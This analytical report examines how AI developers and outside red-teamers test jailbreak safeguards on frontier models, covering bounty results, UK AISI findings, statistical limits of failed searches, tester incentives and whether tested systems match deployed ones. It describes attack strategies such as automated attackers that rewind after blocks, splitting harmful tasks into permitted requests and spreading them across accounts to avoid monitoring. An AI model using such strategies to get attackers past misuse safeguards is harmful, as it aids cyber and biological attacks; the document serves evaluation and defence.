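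Anthropic names several limits of the two bounties. Participants could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. They also could not rewind the conversation after a block to try something else. The public bounty used Opus 4.8, and part of the safeguard system has to be trained separately for each model, so participants attacked a defence that was close but not identical to Fable 5's. The private bounty used Fable 5, but it was short and required participants to be verified, which limited the number of attempts.

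In a related internal test, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker could run for up to 400 turns against a target model and rewind whenever it met a block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their ordinary safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%. This is good evidence that the new safeguards are much stronger than the old ones against that attacker. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform against a human expert who can invent a kind of attack that the automated system doesn't try.

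The unnamed partner and UK AISI, both listed in the table, tested whether the launch version would give harmful answers to single requests. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public and got no harmful answers. UK AISI's red-teamers developed their own jailbreak and were getting harmful answers within a few hours. The partner's result therefore gives little idea of how Fable 5 would fare against someone who can develop new jailbreaks. Resistance to known jailbreaks, which FAR.AI's leaderboard measures, is still useful because many would-be attackers will only copy what they find online.

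Trajectory Labs also got Opus 4.8, behind Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The team had developed the attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. Anthropic counts this as one strategy for one task, which is fair because the team's other jailbreaks were on simpler tasks and did not carry over to new ones. Still, a person who wants to exploit one particular browser flaw doesn't need a universal jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak is less dangerous mainly because the attacker has to repeat the work for each new target.

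Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. Few such standards can be checked by outsiders. Trajectory Labs' five days are roughly consistent with it, but the UK AISI result is harder to reconcile. The institute had a jailbreak for single questions within hours, and about two days later it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. It had not reliably completed a long attack by the release, but it was still modifying its approach and thought it might succeed. The published account therefore ends at about the point where the testing would count as lasting "several days".

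UK AISI warned that its timings should not be used to rank Fable 5 against other models. The testing window was short, and the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Some of those two days probably went into building tools it can reuse. If so, the institute would need less time to break equally strong safeguards on a successor to Fable 5.

Whether UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in its first few hours depends partly on the definition. Its first attack worked on questions about vulnerability discovery and exploitation, among other areas, which sounds fairly general. But Anthropic reserves the term for attacks that unlock most or all hacking tasks at once, and many of its test tasks require the model to carry out a long series of actions. The first attack does not meet that definition. The stricter definition is reasonable for hacking, where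 most of the danger comes from a model that does the work itself. Fable 5's classifiers are also built for such work. When Anthropic ran them on 410 attempts at an exploit development benchmark, they flagged 407, but after an average of 27 turns, and someone who needed only one good answer would have it long before then.

The launch announcement, which is what most people read, gives a rosier picture than the system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports "over 1,000 hours" of bounty testing with no universal jailbreak, while the system card says "on the order of 1,000 hours". The announcement mentions that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, but not that the institute was getting answers to single questions within hours. It also omits the Firefox exploit and the fact that the public bounty ran on a different model. None of the announcement's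 claims about this testing are false, and the system card came out on the same day.

### Later models

Less was published about outside safeguard tests after the summer of 2026, although the models got more capable. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety framework. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and cites internal tests and a programme of external testing and repair.

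OpenAI mostly strengthened the systems around GPT-5.6, such as the classifiers, but for Astra it invested further in training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. The jailbreak scores in the card's robustness chapter measure only the model's own resistance, with the production safeguards switched off. In one test, AI attackers wrote the harmful prompts, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This reduces the chance that Astra scored well only because it had learned to recognise the attacker it trained against. However, many of the prompts were designed to beat earlier GPT models, so the comparison with those models favours Astra.

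The same chapter includes an outside evaluation with Gray Swan, but it covers indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. A good score there has little bearing on whether a malicious user could get help with an attack.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on 1 September, and reports in its system card that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI did not get the unrestricted version, Mythos 5.1, before release. The institute was able to test the earlier Mythos 5, although access to that model was also limited. The decision removed a well-qualified outside tester from part of the pre-release work, but it doesn't show whether outsiders attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, because a test of Mythos measures what the model can do without them.

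Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls its cybersecurity and biology safeguards strong and cites them as the reason everyone can use the model. UK AISI appears again in the system card, but the commentator Mowshowitz's outline of the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts UK AISI's testing under alignment. That category covers how the model behaves of its own accord, not whether users can get past its safeguards.

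### Comparing the two companies' reports

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 but had found none for long tasks with Fable 5. These results probably give some indication that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak, since the institute got GPT-5.6 to complete the kind of long hacking task that it could not yet reliably complete with Fable 5. But it tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and Fable 5 in one compressed window, and it asked readers not to compare the two models on this basis.

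The companies also use the word "universal" differently. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak from its private testers produced forbidden output on multiple examples, then tried the promising ones on longer tasks. Anthropic requires a jailbreak to work on most or all of the hacking tasks. An attack that passed OpenAI's first check might count as narrow at Anthropic, so a company with a looser definition will report more universal jailbreaks even if its safeguards are equally good.

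Anthropic's account of Fable 5 is more useful than OpenAI's for judging how hard the testers tried. Anthropic names most of its testers, gives the hours or days that several of them spent, and includes attacks that partly worked. OpenAI does not name the four private organisations or say how many hours they worked. It states that "all findings from this testing were mitigated before launch", but does not report how many jailbreaks the organisations found.

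OpenAI gives more detail than Anthropic about testers' access. It describes what its testers could see and notes that real attackers would see less, which helps readers interpret a jailbreak found in a few hours. It also published its main result on launch day, though the result was clearly bad news. Anthropic's card identifies which testers worked on a stand-in model, but it is less specific about how much the outside experts knew about the classifiers they were attacking.

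The two companies also report UK AISI's findings differently. Anthropic published the institute's own statement on Fable 5, including the warning about comparisons, while OpenAI summarised the findings on GPT-5.6 in its own words. OpenAI's summary is frank, but a reader can't tell whether it left out any of the institute's caveats, or how long the testers took to break the system in the last round compared with the first.

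## What a failed search for jailbreaks shows

One working jailbreak refutes the claim that nobody can get past a model's safeguards, but a failed search can't prove that claim, because the next person to try may succeed. A failed search can only put a probable upper limit on how easy a jailbreak is to find, and that limit is often higher than a phrase like "thousands of hours" suggests.

Red-teaming should measure how easy jailbreaks are to find, because they usually exist. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If testers find none in the next system, the safest guess is that they needed more time or skill.

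### How much zero finds can rule out

Suppose that attackers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that finding nothing in one hour doesn't change the chance of finding one in the next. T hours of attack contain T/h very short slices of h hours each. The chance of finding nothing in one slice is about 1 − rh, so the chance of finding nothing in any of them is about (1 − rh)^(T/h), which approaches exp(−rT) as the slices shrink.

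Many values of r are compatible with a test that found nothing. Statisticians usually reject a value if it would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. Solving exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T.

For the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's 2024 test, the limit is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If 1,000 attackers later spend ten hours each on the same system, they would find ten jailbreaks on average at that rate, and the null result doesn't rule this out. Even at a tenth of that rate, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

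The upper limit on the jailbreak rate runs from about one per 1,080 hours to one per 2,470 across the interval that Sharma and colleagues give for the hours. Cunningham and colleagues later tested a production system for 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, which gives a looser limit of about one per 580 hours. The limit is looser because people spent less time attacking the later system, so it doesn't show that the system is weaker.

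FAR.AI built attacks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* by combining publicly known techniques, and ran 1,000 random combinations against each model. None was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But with no successes in 1,000 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so this collection alone could contain some 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

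FAR.AI reports this null result as a dollar figure. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. FAR.AI adds that this is "not a certificate of safety". The dollar figure is more useful than a report that none was found, because it shows how far the search went.

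The limit also applies only to the kinds of harm and attack tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which it considers more powerful but more expensive. This may help explain why it found nothing against GPT-5.6 Sol with its tools in the same summer that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests.

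### Whose hours they were

The formula treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, which can make its results badly misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert needs six hours on average to break a system and nobody else can break it. If experts supply only six of the 3,000 hours in a test, the expected number of jailbreaks found is one. The chance of finding none is exp(−1), so the system would pass the test 37% of the time even though an expert can typically break it within a working day.

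If experts supply thirty of the hours and need an average of six hours to find a jailbreak, they would be expected to find five, and the chance that they find none is exp(−5), which is under 1%. A null result from the same 3,000 total hours would then be strong evidence that experts need longer than six hours on average.

The 3/T limit is technically correct in the first case, since the average rate over all the hours is one find per 3,000, which is within the limit of one per 1,000. But the limit holds only for future attackers with the same mix of skill, and a determined group could consist entirely of experts. To rule out an expert rate of one find per six hours, a developer needs 18 expert hours without a find (three times six), and the other 2,982 hours of a 3,000-hour search don't count toward that. A total therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many hours came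 from people at each skill level.

Real differences in skill can be almost this stark. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, most of which involved tricking an AI system into revealing protected data. Of the 124 teams that solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the hardest one, compared with one of the other 93 active teams. The comparison is slightly circular because the hardest challenge counted towards the ten, but this can have affected only one team's grouping, since 72 of the 73 solved all 11. About half of the weaker teams never attempted the hardest challenge, so their hours in the contest did not test it.

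FAR.AI's results show what an experienced red-teamer can add to a random search. The red-teamer put together 500 combinations from the same set of techniques.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per attempt, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two searches mostly succeeded in the same areas, so the expert seems to have been better at exploiting weaknesses that random search also exposed. For the two models that neither search jailbroke, the expert's 500 failures are probably better evidence that the safeguards work than the 1,000 random ones.

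How long each person kept going also matters. Anthropic's best estimate for the 2024 test averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. When Cunningham and colleagues later tested the single "exchange" classifier, the one participant who found a universal jailbreak reported spending 100 hours on it. In the constant-rate model, 100 people working one hour each are equivalent to one person working 100 hours. But if attackers need their first few dozen hours to learn how a system behaves, many short efforts are worth much less than a few long ones.

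### What testers are paid for

Payment affects who takes part and when they stop, so it also affects what a failed search means. Someone paid only for success earns, on average, the reward multiplied by the number of jailbreaks they find per hour. If the reward is $35,000 and they find one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, they earn $35 an hour. Suppose a specialist can earn $150 an hour elsewhere. The money alone is then reason to enter only if they expect to find a jailbreak within about 233 hours.

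If the safeguards look too strong for the reward to justify the work, a specialist stays away or gives up early. The developer then records few expert hours because the target looked hard, and can't tell whether an expert would have needed 300 hours or 3,000. A higher reward lets the bounty test stronger safeguards. But many people must take part for fun or reputation, since Gray Swan's 2025 competition gave cash prizes to only 161 people, fewer than one in ten participants.

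Hourly pay keeps specialists working on a hard target, but they earn as much for trying familiar tricks as for thinking of new ones. Testers who hope for repeat business or own shares in the developer may prefer not to find a serious problem just before a launch.

Some recorded effort isn't an attack on the safeguards. Many of the best-scoring reports in Anthropic's 2024 test exploited the grader. In the later programmes, some people may have joined to use the model for other purposes, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This is a sensible way to avoid overcounting attempts, but it would also exclude an attacker skilled enough to be refused very rarely.

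Finders may also keep a jailbreak to themselves to sell it, use it, or save it for a contest with a bigger prize. If finders report only a fraction q of their jailbreaks, zero reports in T hours puts the limit on the true rate at 3/(qT). If half go unreported, the limit for 3,000 hours rises from one per 1,000 hours to one per 500. Nobody knows q for any of these programmes.

Outside the formal programmes, q may be lower still. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. If so, a developer that receives no reports after launch can't conclude that nobody has found a jailbreak.

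Some researchers never enter because they dislike the terms, such as an NDA or an identity check. Their absence weakens the test most when they are more skilled than the people who accept. A researcher who makes a living from publishing attacks has more to lose from an NDA than a newcomer does, so strict terms may remove some of the most valuable testing hours.

### Attackers who learn from each other, and from machines

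In a contest that rewards the first person to find a jailbreak, participants have good reason to hide their progress from one another. A hundred of them may spend their first afternoon trying the same well-known tricks, and the developer will count several hundred hours of searching that one person could have done in an afternoon. Attackers who share partial successes can start where others stopped, so their rate of finding jailbreaks may rise over time. That rate can also fall as they use up the easy ideas and the developer fixes known flaws.

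Once someone shares a jailbreak, other attackers can copy it. The relevant measure is therefore how long all attackers together take to find the first one, and that time gets shorter with every attacker who joins.

Davies said that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, and he expects this to continue. A test from two years ago is therefore weak evidence of what attackers could achieve in the same number of hours now.

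Automation makes hours of human testing an even poorer guide to how strong a safeguard is. In 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had defeated classifiers that human attackers had fully broken only once in thousands of hours. A failed search by human testers therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the success rate of automated attacks. Developers who claim their safeguards resist automated attacks have to test against them, and report the computing time or number of queries as well as the hours.

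### From attacker effort to risk

A developer that knows how long skilled people need to break its safeguards must still decide whether that is long enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a problem of choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold for an acceptable result, and offers the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one solution.

The hypothetical developer uses two groups of testers. It hires contractors for their record of getting past safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply. It also runs a public bounty, partly to attract a wider variety of attacks, and pays participants only for the requests they fulfil. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, so that the others keep making an effort. Contractors may not hold equity in the company.

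The testers have advantages over real attackers. They can attempt the harmful requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest. They also receive a score for every answer they submit, from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for one as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. They may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as a real attacker might.

In the safety case, experts judge that a novice attacker gains nothing from more than three answers a day, because the rest of the day is spent on laboratory work or similar tasks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in one sitting. To prevent this, the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner.

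The developer plots each tester's results as a separate curve, which distinguishes an expert who needs six hours from a beginner who needs sixty. Null results are still a problem. If a tester works for 60 days without success, the curve shows only that this person needs more than 60 days, and the developer has to guess how it continues.

The "uplift model" then turns the curves into an estimate of risk. It concerns novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

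a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attacker who spends time t will succeed, and f(t) describes how attackers' patience is distributed. The developer calculates this once for a world without its model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

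The red-team results enter the model through p(t). Suppose a novice using an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days (r now counts requests). If getting those requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. In this model, the safeguards delay attacks without making any of them impossible, and some attackers give up because of the delay.

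Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 90 requests to build a weapon, and that one who gets them all has a 5% chance of success. Twenty novices try each year, each making three requests a day. With an unguarded model this takes 30 days, and half of them would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year. According to the red team, the safeguards add 60 days. Only one novice in ten would persist for 90 days, so expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. If there would be 0.02 a year without the model, the safeguarded model adds 0.08.

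The developer compares the added risk with a threshold it set in advance. If the threshold is equivalent to 0.1 successes a year, the model passes. But if one novice in five would persist for 90 days instead of one in ten, and everything else is unchanged, the model adds 0.18 successes a year and fails. The red team's work is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on a guess about how long people planning mass murder would keep trying.

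Most of the inputs are guesses of this kind:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unguarded model | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Requests a novice would make per day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
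| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team results, extrapolated, with expert adjustments for illegal ways round a ban |

Someone also has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable, which sets the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest making each assumption pessimistic enough that the estimate errs on the high side, but warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

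The model's assumption that attempts are independent looks especially doubtful, because a published jailbreak helps every attacker at once. The safety case addresses this with a separate simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use what they learn. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which should be in time. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the argument fails for any harm that an attacker can cause within days.

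Despite the guesswork, this calculation is a better use of red-team results than announcing a number of hours. The developer has to write down which attackers it has in mind and how patient it thinks they are, and critics can then dispute each of those assumptions. The calculation is much less useful against skilled and well-funded groups, which it leaves out.

### Is slow and costly good enough?

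Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that even breakable safeguards are good enough if they make attacks so slow and expensive that most attackers give up and the rest get caught.

UK AISI's account of its automated attack gives this reply some support. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time and smaller budgets. The institute also ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans. It thinks ordinary accounts would probably have been banned for setting off the classifiers so often, which is plausible, though the test didn't check it.

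The weaker claim needs evidence about detection as well as difficulty, and an ordinary null result is evidence only about difficulty. Suppose an attacker finds jailbreaks at a rate of r per hour and monitoring catches such attackers at a rate of d per hour. If both rates are constant and a caught attacker can't return, the chance that the attacker succeeds before being caught is r/(r + d). An attacker who needs 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak will succeed about 5% of the time if monitoring takes five hours on average to catch them, and half the time if it also takes 100 hours.

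To estimate d, a developer could leave its monitoring on during a test and report when it would have banned each tester and how many had succeeded by then. Clymer and colleagues' procedure already records the bans. The developer would also have to show how often the monitoring flags innocent users, because people soon ignore constant alerts. Someone also has to act on the alerts before the attacker has what they need, since banning an account doesn't take back the answers it has already received.

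Testers would also have to try to avoid detection. Most bounties give them little reason to, and results from a tester who sets off the classifiers hundreds of times are weak evidence about someone who takes care not to. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, point out that an attacker can spread a dangerous task over many separate requests that each look harmless. Monitoring that judges one conversation at a time may then have nothing to detect. A developer who relies on catching attackers needs tests in which people spread their requests over weeks, and perhaps over several accounts.

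Finally, the difficulty of finding a jailbreak hinders misuse only if the people who might do harm have to find it themselves. If one enthusiast spends 100 hours on a jailbreak and posts it online, anyone else can use it until the developer notices and fixes it. So the developer should also measure how quickly it finds and blocks jailbreaks that are already circulating.

Attackers can also switch to another model. FAR.AI describes a race in which an attacker refused by one model tries others until they give up, attract attention or find one that works. It put the price of a universal jailbreak at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but at $58 for Grok 4.5. So even if a developer's safeguards make its own model slow and expensive to misuse, an attacker can get much the same help elsewhere. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, a rival's weak safeguards would even count in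 the developer's favour, because they raise the risk that exists without its model and so reduce the risk the model adds.

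## Whether the system tested is the system in use

When experts spend hours attacking a system, the results are evidence about that system, but customers rarely use exactly the same one. The two can differ in the kind of harm involved, the product, the questions asked, the safeguards switched on and the underlying model. Some of these differences make safeguards look stronger than they are, and others weaker.

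### Five lines of scope

A result in one harm domain, such as biology, doesn't carry over to another, such as cybersecurity. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold rise in the effort needed for a jailbreak, but the rise applied only to certain categories of request. The weaker domain may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against its models with the production safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and 59.0% of the cyber ones, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, resisted 97.3% and 91.5%. The prompts targeted older models, which favours Astra, perhaps more so in biology. A developer that quotes only its best-defended domain makes the whole system look stronger than it is.

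Testing only some products leaves other routes untested, and a real attacker can pick the weakest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, so a null result there would be weak evidence about ChatGPT. The difference between products can be large. When Anthropic sent harmful requests to Claude Fable 5.1 without its classifiers, the model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of them through the API with no system prompt, but to only 0.5% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies one.

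Vetted customers may use yet another version of the system. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme loosens the cyber safeguards for security professionals, which raises Astra's completion rate on one set of exploit-writing tasks from 2.4% to 92%. An attacker who took over one of those accounts would face much weaker safeguards than a tester with an ordinary account. OpenAI includes such takeovers in its threat model.

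The question set also matters, since five or ten fixed questions have to represent a whole field. If the developer drew its questions at random, a jailbreak that works on 80% of all dangerous biology questions would answer all five only 33% of the time, and all ten only 11% of the time. The contest would usually end without a winner, even though the attacker could get answers to four out of five dangerous questions. A strict all-or-nothing rule therefore makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

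Easy test tasks can make safeguards look weaker than they are in real use. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, but according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the company described most of those tasks as simple and unrepresentative of real use. Some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

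A developer that writes the test questions may also unintentionally make its safeguards stronger on those questions than on others in the same field. One remedy is to let the testers write their own. Gray Swan wrote its own questions for Fable 5.1, and its automated attacker got useful information on two of 100 dual-use queries (those with both harmless and harmful applications) and on none of 100 harmful ones.

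A developer can test the model alone, the classifiers alone, or the whole system, including account bans. Testing the model alone makes the product look weaker than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.8% in biology, but in the product a monitor also screened its answers, and that monitor caught 94.8% of the biological cases in a separate test. Testing a classifier alone can make the product look weaker than it is, because the model might have refused anyway, or stronger, because the model might have produced an answer in a form the classifier has never seen.

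Separate tests are still useful because they show the developer which part to repair. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will make different mistakes. Only an attack on both together can show whether they do.

Most tests exempt the testers from bans, which makes the attack easier for them than for a real attacker. The exemption may matter more with Astra than it used to, because OpenAI now has the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. A real attacker who keeps setting off the classifiers may end up facing a stricter model, while an exempt tester keeps attacking the ordinary one. Finding nothing is therefore better evidence that the safeguards work when testers are exempt than when bans are in force, but a jailbreak found by exempt testers may be one that a real attacker would lose their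 account trying to develop.

Finally, the model tested can differ from the model in use. In several of the tests that Anthropic reported for Fable 5, the safeguards were running on the older Opus 4.8. The safeguards differed in one part, a probe (a small classifier that runs on the model's internal activity), which Anthropic retrained for Opus 4.8 on the same data. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which version of the probe is better, so it is unknown whether these tests overstate or understate how well the safeguards work on Fable 5.

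Opus 4.8 is much less skilled than Fable 5 at writing exploits, so tests on it can make the safeguards look more effective than they are. In Anthropic's test of exploit-writing against the Firefox browser, with all safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of trials and the model underneath Fable 5 did so in 88.4%. A tester may get past the safeguards on Opus 4.8 and still fail because the model isn't good enough. Anthropic reduced this problem by choosing tasks that older models could usually complete. Trajectory Labs did get Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw, but that model is poor at this kind of work, and the same jailbreak would have been considerably more useful to an attacker on Fable 5, if it had worked there.

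### Why long tasks need their own tests

In most early jailbreak contests, participants tried to get a model to answer questions. In cybersecurity, the greater worry is a model that works as an agent, running commands and reading the results for hours. A jailbreak that gets one answer may not keep working throughout such a task. UK AISI, for example, got answers from Fable 5 within hours, but after two more days it still could not get the model to complete long attacks reliably.

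Because of this difference, OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that unlock a single task. It argues that serious help with hacking takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns". If an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each turn, the model's work gets worse and the attacker's costs grow exponentially.

Whether an attacker's effort grows exponentially depends on what happens after a block. In a 50-step attack where each disguised request has an independent 90% chance of getting through, an attacker who has to start again after every block will need about 1,930 requests on average to finish. If they can go back one step and try again, they will need about 56. Anthropic lets its own automated attacker go back in this way, on the grounds that real attackers could also break a task into smaller pieces.

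OpenAI's argument therefore depends on blocks having serious consequences for the attacker, mainly the risk of losing the account, as well as on the number of turns. The 56 requests would include about six blocks, which might be enough for OpenAI to restrict or ban the user. A test that exempts its attackers from bans leaves out the risk that the argument depends on.

A single jailbreak that lasts through a whole task would undermine OpenAI's argument, since the attacker would not need a new one at each turn. UK AISI has already found such jailbreaks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic settings. The institute then found similar jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's argument is therefore no longer reassuring, though these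 results support the company's decision to look for universal jailbreaks first.

Refuting the claim that narrow failures matter less would require showing that an attacker can assemble a serious attack from separate pieces of help, without a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs came fairly close with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, the firm spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes, tests for those fixes and worked examples, without telling the model what the target was.

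In four of the ten sessions, the testers produced a working exploit after a less capable second model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it reports no run in which the weaker model attempted the four exploits alone. That experiment would be easy to do. If the weaker model failed alone but succeeded with Fable 5.1's permitted answers, attackers would be getting uplift without any jailbreak, and a count of universal jailbreaks would not include it.

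OpenAI's position had changed by September. Its threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI still prioritizes widely reusable attacks, but it now also tracks narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm.

OpenAI expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, presumably between laboratory sessions. For its GPT-5.5 bounty, it instead asked for one prompt that would get answers to five questions from a clean chat. That task is harder than the real one in that the attacker can't adapt the prompt to each question, but easier in that the monitoring has no earlier conversations to use.

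### How quickly results age

If a test takes two months to run and another month to write up, most customers may have stopped using the tested model by the time the report is finished. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days. OpenAI accepted applications for the GPT-5.5 bounty until 22 June 2026 and published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so anyone who applied on the last day had at most 17 days to attack GPT-5.5 before the company had a newer model.

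The safeguards also change between releases. Anthropic updates Claude.ai's standing instructions and its classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, and for this reason calls one set of Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot". Two days after the launch it had already revised the system card because it had changed how one safeguard behaved. (That one restricts help with building advanced AI models, not with weapons or hacking.)

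The developer can also change what it forbids, which is less obvious. Fable 5's safeguards were built to block searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 will do these searches for any customer, though it still blocks them in compiled programs. A request that counted as a jailbreak if it succeeded in June was therefore permitted by September. When Trajectory Labs submitted 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, Anthropic set one aside because the model had only found and patched a flaw, which the policy permits. A fall in reported jailbreaks from one model to the next may partly reflect a looser policy.

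Test suites change as well, and a careful developer reruns its older models on the new version. Anthropic did this with its automated attacker in September, after removing two tasks and adding seven. On the revised suite, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. The 5% that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in June came from the old suite, so it isn't directly comparable with a new figure for Fable 5.1.

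### Whether a repair fixes more than one attack

When a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer can block that technique or fix the weakness it exploits, so that related techniques fail too. Either repair passes the most obvious retest, running the reported attack again. GPT-5.6's perfect score against one jailbreak after OpenAI's repairs came from this kind of retest.

Replaying old attacks is a weak test because new safeguards often handle fixed attacks well. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and used a panel of three AI judges to decide which apparent successes were real. The models stopped nearly all attacks that relied on a fixed disguise. Most successes came from attacks that adapted step by step to the model's responses.

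Rerunning an old attack on updated safeguards can miss a weakness that an adapted attack would still exploit. Trajectory Labs adapted its Firefox attack to Fable 5's launch safeguards in five days. The original attack would presumably have failed against those safeguards, so if Anthropic had rerun only that one, it could have recorded the problem as solved.

For Astra, OpenAI reports three kinds of retest, with different results:

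| Retest | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay of jailbreaks found in earlier testing | No working exploits from the known cyber jailbreaks |
| Systematic variations on known attacks | No working exploits |
| Automated search for new techniques | Further jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development |

If the repairs had blocked only the reported wording, some of the variations in the middle row should have got through. None did, so Astra's defences probably cover at least close variations of known attacks. The last row shows that the defences missed some new jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it has since added protections against.

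The middle row would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had reported how the same variations performed against GPT-5.6. A variation that never worked on any model will fail on the new one regardless of what the developer repaired. A good retest therefore starts with variations that succeed on the old version and counts how many still succeed on the new one. Someone outside the repair team should write them, because people who know what they just fixed tend to think of variations that the fix covers.

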